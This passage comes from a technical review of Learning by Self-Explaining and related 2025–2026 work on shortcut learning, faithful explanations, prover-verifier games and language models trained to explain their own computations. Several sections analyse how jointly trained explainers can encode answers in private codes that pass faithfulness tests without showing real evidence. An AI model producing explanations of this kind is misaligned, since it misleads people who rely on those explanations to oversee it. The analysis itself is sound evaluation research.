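The scoring of rules in the neuro-symbolic version makes the difficulty precise. Let *R* be the true rule for a class and *C* the confounder, and suppose that *C* is present in every training picture of the class. A rule's score is the share of pictures in the class where it holds minus the share in other classes. Within the class, "*R* and *C*" holds exactly as often as *R* alone. The difference between the two scores is therefore

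$$\rho(R \wedge C) - \rho(R) = P(R \mid \text{other classes}) - P(R \wedge C \mid \text{other classes}) \ge 0$$

The result cannot be negative, because adding a condition to a rule never makes it hold in more pictures. With ideal scoring, the confounded rule therefore always scores at least as high as the true one, so any preference for the true rule must come from something other than the scoring. This argument does not come from the paper.

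The encoder's uncertainty is one possible explanation for why the LSX model favoured the true rule over the shortcut. Suppose the encoder assigns a probability of 0.97 to each property and the critic multiplies these probabilities. "A large cube and a large cylinder" has four properties and scores 0.97⁴, or about 0.885, within its class. Adding "grey" lowers this to 0.859, so the true rule scores higher overall unless the extra condition reduces false alarms by more than 0.026. In the CLEVR-Hans3 test without clean pictures, the critic set had only 50 pictures, and there may have been few false alarms to remove. The sample explanations fit this account. For four class 1 pictures, the ordinary model gave much weight to the grey of the cube, while the LSX model ignored it and highlighted the large cube and large cylinder.

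If this is the reason, the critic favours short rules whether or not they are true. This helps here because the confounder is an unnecessary addition to the true rule, but it would hurt if the confounder alone predicted the class and took fewer words to state than the true rule.

The convolutional version has no rules, so the gain on DecoyMNIST needs a different explanation. It may come from the attribution technique, which multiplies the network's sensitivity to a pixel by the pixel's brightness. The strokes of a digit are bright and cover many pixels. The patches are small, and their shade of grey depends on the digit, so some are darker than others. A dark patch contributes little to the explanation even if the network relies on it heavily. A critic that makes only one pass through the explanations may therefore learn faster when they highlight the strokes, and its feedback would push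 the learner towards the digit. This too is conjecture, but one could test it by making all the patches bright or by using an attribution technique that ignores brightness. If it is right, LSX might not remove a shortcut based on a bright logo.

### How methods of correcting shortcuts compared in 2026

All the LSX results above come from the team that developed the method. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, April 2026) re-implemented five other correction methods and compared them on the same biased networks. It did not include LSX, so it neither confirms nor contradicts the LSX results.

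The networks learned to classify synthetic squares, photographs of faces, tissue samples from two hospitals, and ovarian follicles. Eight of the nine versions of these data sets had only 1,000 pictures each for training and validation, including eight training pictures and two validation pictures of the rarest combination of class and confounder. Delzer and Bender measured accuracy separately for each combination and averaged the results. On this measure, a network that relies entirely on the confounder can score as low as 50%. The last column of the table averages their figures over the nine versions.

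| Method | How it corrects the network | What it requires | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 64.7% |
| DFR | Retrains the last layer on a balanced set | Labels for the confounder | 68.8% |
| Group DRO | Gives more weight to groups with high error | Labels for the confounder | 71.3% |
| P-ClArC | Removes the confounder from the network's internal representation | Labels for the confounder | 75.2% |
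| RR-ClArC | Penalises sensitivity to the confounder | Labels for the confounder | 78.9% |
| CFKD | Adds altered pictures that expose the shortcut | A teacher who can judge the pictures | 84.1% |

Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation (CFKD) did best overall. It alters each picture just enough to change the network's decision, and a teacher judges whether the altered picture belongs to the new class. If it does not, the network has responded to something irrelevant, and CFKD adds the altered picture to the training set with its original label. Like XIL, CFKD uses outside feedback on explanations. In the study, a second network trained on unbiased data stood in for a human expert as the teacher.

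The ranking needs some caution because Bender helped develop CFKD, and most of DFR's balanced sets had only 32 pictures, which put it at a disadvantage. No method did best in every test. On one version of the tissue data, where the confounder was a colour cast, CFKD brought no improvement and DFR did best. On the other version, RR-ClArC raised accuracy from 55.3% to 81.3%. RR-ClArC works much like the penalty that Schramowski and colleagues used on the beet leaves, but it identifies the confounder by a direction in the network's internal representation instead of a region of the picture. Its success gives some support to the idea that a confounder such as colour requires a different kind of explanation from a pixel map, although it did not help on the colour-cast version.

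The other four methods depend on knowing which pictures contain the confounder. Delzer and Bender also tried to get these labels semi-automatically, by grouping similar heat maps, but could not get usable labels for four of the nine versions. For the rest, the results were often worse than with correct labels. For the follicles, RR-ClArC fell from 79.8% with correct labels to 68.8%, below the 72.5% of the uncorrected network. LSX doesn't need these labels, which would be an advantage if its gains without clean data held up on tasks like these.

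CFKD is also the only one of the five that can work when every training picture of a class has the confounder, as in the DecoyMNIST test, because its teacher supplies the information that the pictures lack. The LSX critic has no such source, so LSX's success on DecoyMNIST needs testing with other confounders and by other groups.

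## Whether the explanations became more faithful, and what was learned by 2026

LSX improved nearly all the scores that Stammer and colleagues used to judge explanations. Some of these scores measure faithfulness, and others measure *separability*, which is how easily a simple model can predict the class from an explanation. Separability can rise because the explanations show better evidence or because the correct answer has leaked into them.

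### Deletion tests

Stammer and colleagues tested faithfulness by deleting parts of the input. *Comprehensiveness* is the loss in performance after deleting the features that the explanation ranks highest. It should be high, because a model should do worse without the features it depends on. *Sufficiency* is the loss after deleting everything else, and it should be low. For the concept tables of the neuro-symbolic version, the two scores for an input *x* are

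$$\text{comp} = \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{q\in B}\big[p(x)-p(x\setminus x_q)\big] \qquad \text{suff} = \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{q\in B}\big[p(x)-p(x_q)\big]$$

Here *p* is the model's confidence in the class it predicted for the intact input, and *x_q* is the top-ranked *q*% of the entries. *B* contains the percentages 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50. Suppose a classifier is 90% confident that a bird is a crow. Its confidence falls to 20% without the top-ranked *q*% of properties, and to 85% with only those properties. For that value of *q*, comprehensiveness is 70 percentage points and sufficiency is 5.

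The deletion test has to be adapted for images, because a picture with missing pixels looks unlike anything in the training set, so accuracy may fall whichever pixels are missing. Stammer and colleagues set the deleted pixels to the median brightness, measured accuracy instead of confidence, and compared the result with deleting random pixels.

| Data set | Comprehensiveness, ordinary → LSX | Sufficiency, ordinary → LSX |
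|---|---|---|
| MNIST | −1.34 ± 0.39 → 16.49 ± 2.79 | 23.11 ± 1.18 → −0.21 ± 4.18 |
| ChestMNIST | 13.98 ± 0.43 → 18.84 ± 0.38 | −4.20 ± 1.84 → −8.55 ± 1.92 |
| CLEVR-Hans3 | 59.30 ± 3.60 → 63.26 ± 2.57 | 21.67 ± 4.55 → 7.73 ± 1.28 |
| CUB-10 | 64.54 ± 0.20 → 64.59 ± 0.23 | 10.44 ± 0.45 → 6.30 ± 0.34 |

The original explanations for MNIST were poor, as measured by the comprehensiveness score. Deleting the pixels they ranked highest reduced accuracy slightly less than deleting random pixels, even though most random deletions change nothing because most of a digit image is black. After LSX, deleting the top-ranked pixels reduced accuracy by 16 points more than deleting random ones.

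Sufficiency improved on all four data sets. Comprehensiveness barely changed on the bird data set, and its gain on CLEVR-Hans3 is about as large as the spread between runs, although Stammer and colleagues report a strong improvement in both scores on all data sets.

The sufficiency scores for pixels are hard to interpret because the paper gives the same formula for them as for comprehensiveness, apparently by mistake. If the scores compare keeping the top-ranked pixels with keeping the same number of random ones, the MNIST score of −0.21 means that the top-ranked pixels were no more useful to the network than random ones. That would still be an improvement, since they were much less useful than random ones before LSX.

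### Reading the class off an explanation

Stammer and colleagues measured separability by training a linear model to predict the correct class from the explanation alone, then testing it on explanations it had not seen. For comparison, the last column of the table gives the LSX learner's accuracy on pictures.

| Data set | Class read from ordinary explanations | Class read from LSX explanations | LSX learner's accuracy |
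|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 12.32% | 99.91% | 98.03% |
| ChestMNIST | 74.87% | 99.92% | 63.41% |
| CLEVR-Hans3 | 93.48% | 100% | 99.08% |
| CUB-10 | 100% | 100% | 96.33% |

On MNIST, the linear model did little better than chance before LSX and was almost always right afterwards. A second measure, which divides the spread of explanations within a class by the distance between classes, fell from 2.7 to 0.7. After LSX, sample heat maps within each digit class also look much more alike. Stammer and colleagues conclude that the explanations became more relevant to the task.

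The chest X-ray results cast doubt on that conclusion. A linear model could identify the class from the explanations 99.92% of the time, but the network that produced them never classified more than 63.41% of the pictures correctly. It is hard to believe that the extra information came from the pictures, which are part of the explanations. They may contain evidence that the network fails to use, but a linear model would have to find nearly perfect evidence in a task that the network does so poorly.

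The correct label is a more likely source, since the method calculates each explanation from the network's output for the true class. Even before LSX, the linear model beat the network on the X-rays by 14 points. The label leak is an inference from the published formula and scores, and the introduction to the code, *Repository for Learning by Self-Explaining*, does not specify which class the evaluation used. Explaining the predicted class instead would test this directly. If the label is leaking, the linear model's score should fall towards the network's own accuracy.

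### How a label could leak

An invented example shows how this could happen without any change in predictions. Suppose that two pixels, A and B, have a brightness of 0.5 in every X-ray, so they contain no information about the patient. The network gives A a weight of +2 and B a weight of −2 in its score for "normal", and the reverse in its score for "abnormal". In an intact picture their contributions cancel out. Multiplying brightness by sensitivity gives these explanations:

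| True class | Pixel A | Pixel B |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | +1 | −1 |
| Abnormal | −1 | +1 |

A critic can now get every answer right from the sign of one pixel. Stammer and colleagues argue that training on both losses prevents the learner from giving useful explanations that play no part in its decisions. In this example, however, the critic's loss is close to zero and the task loss is the same as without the two pixels, so the joint loss does not favour real evidence over such a code.

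*Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) had already shown that when one model selects the important features and a second makes a prediction from them, training the two together can lead the selection itself to encode the prediction. For example, the first model might select a top-left pixel for every cat and a bottom-right pixel for every dog. The paper's test, EVAL-X, uses a separate predictor that learns to estimate the class from any subset of the input. Its training does not teach it the code, so it exposes selections that contain little real evidence. Stammer and colleagues did not run a test of this kind.

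Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues avoided the problem differently in *Evaluating Explanations* (2020, published in 2022). Their student model gets explanations during training but not at test time, so a code hidden in them is useless unless it also teaches the student something about inputs without explanations. They warn that if explanations are available at test time, both genuine and trivial ones can reveal the teacher's answer. The convolutional critic in LSX has this risk because its feedback is its error on the explanations themselves. A critic that learned from explanations and then classified ordinary pictures would be a better safeguard.

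The best reply to the leakage objection is that the deletion tests also improved. These tests measure how the learner responds to changes in the input, so a heat map that only looked convincing would not do well on them. But they don't rule out a code like the one above. In a normal X-ray, the explanation ranks pixel A highest, and deleting A by turning it black lowers the "normal" score by 1 and raises the "abnormal" score by 1. In an abnormal X-ray, it ranks B highest, and deleting B has the opposite effect. Either deletion pushes the network towards the wrong answer, while keeping only the top pixel pushes it towards the right one. The code would therefore score well on comprehensiveness and sufficiency without showing any medical evidence.

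The neuro-symbolic version is better protected because its critic checks each rule against the pictures instead of learning to classify explanations. Its learner also classified 99% of the CLEVR-Hans3 scenes correctly, so the true class adds little information beyond the predicted one. The drop in the sufficiency score from 21.67 to 7.73 on that data set is therefore some of the best evidence that LSX made explanations more faithful.

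### Adding an adversary

"Learning by Self-Explaining" ends by suggesting that models designed to be interpretable might benefit more from the method than models that need a separate explanation technique. Stammer, now at the Max Planck Institute for Informatics, has continued in this direction and argues that AI systems should explain themselves in verifiable statements about concepts, as part of a two-way exchange with users. To make models understandable without making them less capable, Stammer is also studying how they can combine concepts, objects and relations.

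Stammer and researchers in Berlin and Darmstadt developed *Neural Concept Verifier* (Turan, Asadulla and colleagues, 2025). It uses a *prover-verifier game*, in which a prover selects evidence and a verifier decides whether it is convincing. A pretrained model first converts the picture into a list of concepts. A prover called Merlin selects a few concepts that should help the verifier, Arthur, find the right class. A second prover, Morgana, selects concepts that should mislead Arthur. Arthur receives one selection without knowing who made it, and either names a class or abstains.

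Two scores describe the outcome. *Completeness* is how often Arthur names the right class from Merlin's selection. *Soundness* is how often Arthur avoids naming a wrong class from Morgana's selection. Both scores are necessary because if Arthur always abstained, it would have perfect soundness and zero completeness.

Morgana makes it harder for Merlin and Arthur to agree on a code. If Merlin selects "grey beak" for every gull and Arthur learns to answer "gull", Morgana can select the grey beak of a crow and get the same answer. Training penalises Arthur for that mistake, so Merlin has to find concepts that distinguish gulls from other birds. The LSX critic has no such opponent. The true label is also less likely to leak into Merlin's selection, which depends only on the concepts in the picture.

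The theory behind the game gives a lower bound on how much Merlin's selection reveals about a class:

$$I \ge H(Y_k) - H_b(\text{precision}_k)$$

*I* is the average information, in bits, that the selected concepts give about whether a picture belongs to class *k*. *H* is the uncertainty before the concepts are known, and *H_b* is the uncertainty of a yes-or-no event with the given probability. Precision is the probability that two pictures with the same selected concepts are both in the class or both outside it. If half of all pictures belong to the class and precision is 95%, the selected concepts provide at least 0.71 of the 1 bit needed to determine whether a picture belongs to it.

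Completeness and soundness together give a lower bound on precision, but only under two assumptions that one cannot generally check from data. The first is that Morgana is not much weaker than Merlin at finding effective selections. The second limits how unevenly concepts are distributed. Without this limit, Merlin could spread a code over many concepts that rarely occur together in pictures of other classes, leaving Morgana few chances to exploit it. Turan and colleagues therefore treat the theory as motivation and do not measure the guarantee in their experiments.

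So the design guards against private codes but does not rule them out. It also has no principled defence against a confounder that occurs in only one class, since Morgana cannot find it in pictures of other classes. Turan and colleagues do report that the system reduced reliance on shortcuts, although they did not design it for that purpose. The system also addresses a narrower problem than LSX does. Arthur's decision depends on the selected concepts by construction, whereas LSX tries to make an ordinary classifier's explanations more faithful.

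### Language models that learn to describe themselves

Work on language models has instead rewarded explanations for matching the model's measured behaviour. Researchers change something in the input or inside the model, record what happens, and train the model to report the result. If a classifier relies on a grey patch instead of the digit, the LSX critic should ideally reward an explanation that highlights the digit, in the hope that the classifier will start to use the digit, whereas training on measured behaviour rewards an explanation that names the patch.

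Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, first released in November 2025, trained models to answer three kinds of questions about Llama-3.1-8B, a language model with eight billion parameters:

- what kind of text activates a given internal feature, which is a direction in the model's activations;
- how the output changes if an activation from another input replaces the original one;
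- how the answer changes if part of the input is missing.

Existing interpretability methods supplied the correct answers. The table shows results for the first question. Feature scores measure agreement with reference descriptions. Scores for whole activations, which were not in the training data, measure how well a description predicts where the activation occurs.

| Explainer | Unseen features | Whole activations |
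|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 77.1 | 46.9 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| Copying the nearest training example | 58.5 | 38.9 |

The model explained itself better than the larger Llama or Qwen3-8B explained it, which Li and colleagues take as evidence that it has privileged access to its own workings. But two closely related models explained its features about as well, so the advantage seems to come from having similar internal representations, and a model can benefit without explaining itself. Translating the activations into the larger Llama's format beforehand raised that model's score on features from 63.9 to the 74.1 in the table. Li and colleagues kept the target fixed and trained only a copy to explain it, so each self-explainer describes the model as it was before training.

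In December 2025, Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka tested whether training improves simple explanations of text classifications (*Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*). They erased each word of an input in turn to find the one whose removal most reduced the model's confidence in its answer. They used these words to build 50,000 training explanations in each of three styles, in which the model names the important word, blanks it out, or changes a word to reverse the prediction. An explanation counted as faithful if the corresponding edit changed the model's answer.

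The share of faithful explanations rose in 15 of 18 combinations of model, task and style. When the smaller model had to name the word that decided the sentiment of a tweet, the share rose from 12.0% to 30.0%. Often no single word decides the answer, and the training explanations themselves passed only 34.2% of the time, so 30.0% is a better result than it seems. Training on the correct sentiment labels instead had almost no effect (12.6%). The share fell in the other three combinations. For example, it fell from 24.8% to 19.9% when the smaller model had to name the important word in news articles.

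Classification accuracy did not change significantly, so the gain was in the explanations alone.

### Explanations that follow a changing model

Both methods use explanations of the model as it was before training. Training also changes the model's behaviour, so its explanations might describe how it used to behave. Guo, Ruis and colleagues tested this in *Introspective Coupling* (June 2026), mainly with the language model Qwen3-8B. In one task, the model answers a multiple-choice question that contains a hint and predicts whether its answer would change without the hint. The other tasks concern how it judges a user's conduct and when it refuses requests.

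The training loss combines the error on the old explanations with a penalty, weighted by *λ*, for departing from the old behaviour. This is the opposite of the last step in the convolutional version of LSX, which holds the explanations in place while the predictions improve.

The model's behaviour still drifted somewhat despite the penalty. Suppose the model originally switched from B to A when it saw the hint, but answers B either way after training. The explanation it was trained to give, that removing the hint would change its answer, is no longer true. When the old and new behaviour called for different explanations, the model's explanation matched its new behaviour 79% of the time on the hint task, 82% on judgments of conduct and 63% on refusals. Guo and colleagues call this introspective coupling, and they ruled out the possibility that the new behaviour was simply easier to predict.

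Without the penalty, the effect reversed and the explanations matched the old behaviour better. On the hint task, the effect appeared with a penalty as small as about *λ* = 0.005. Guo and colleagues suggest that the training explanations must stay reasonably close to the model's current behaviour, but they also report an experiment with different learning rates that suggests this does not fully explain the effect.

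They also looked for a shared mechanism by copying internal activations from one question to another. Changes that moved the model's answer tended to move its explanation in the same direction (a correlation of 0.89, versus 0.527 in the model trained without the penalty). This is stronger evidence of faithfulness than agreement between outputs alone, because it suggests the same internal states drive both the answer and the explanation.

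Hints make such experiments easy because researchers know in advance what might influence the answer. Other test inputs are much harder to generate automatically, according to a LessWrong post on training models to explain their behaviour. Most random edits have either no effect or an obvious one. It is therefore still unclear how well these results carry over to less artificial decisions.

### Frozen and updated critics

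In LSX, the critic starts afresh each round. *AudioRSI* (Fan, Ren and colleagues, 2026), a system for answering questions about sound recordings, offers some evidence on whether a critic should change along with the model. It uses one model both to write reasoning and to judge it. For each question, the model writes eight lines of reasoning, and a copy of the model compares them in pairs, with the recording as input. The training reward combines the results of these comparisons with a score for the correct answer. At fixed intervals, the current model replaces the critic, unless the model's accuracy has fallen. The table gives accuracy on one test of audio understanding.

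| Critic | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None, reward for correct answers only | 74.6% |
| Separate model, never updated | 75.1% |
| Updated every 1,000 steps | 75.1% |
| Updated every 500 steps | 76.0% |
| Updated every 200 steps | 76.1% |
| Updated every 100 steps | 75.6% |
| Updated every 50 steps | 74.6% |

The best results came from updating the critic every 200 to 500 steps. Fan and colleagues suggest that a critic updated too rarely falls behind the model, while one updated too often makes the reward unstable. But the differences are small. One percentage point is about ten questions, and each result comes from a single training run. The critic that was never updated was also a different model, so comparing it with the others does not isolate the effect of updating.

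Updating a critic does not make it independent of the model it judges. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), a survey of learning from feedback in words, concludes that self-correction gets worse when the critic has the same blind spots as the model. AudioRSI partly avoids this because its critic can check the reasoning against the recording. In an audit of only four cases, three people agreed with all of the critic's judgments. But reasoning can fit the recording without having determined the answer, and Fan and colleagues did not test whether changing the reasoning would change the answer.
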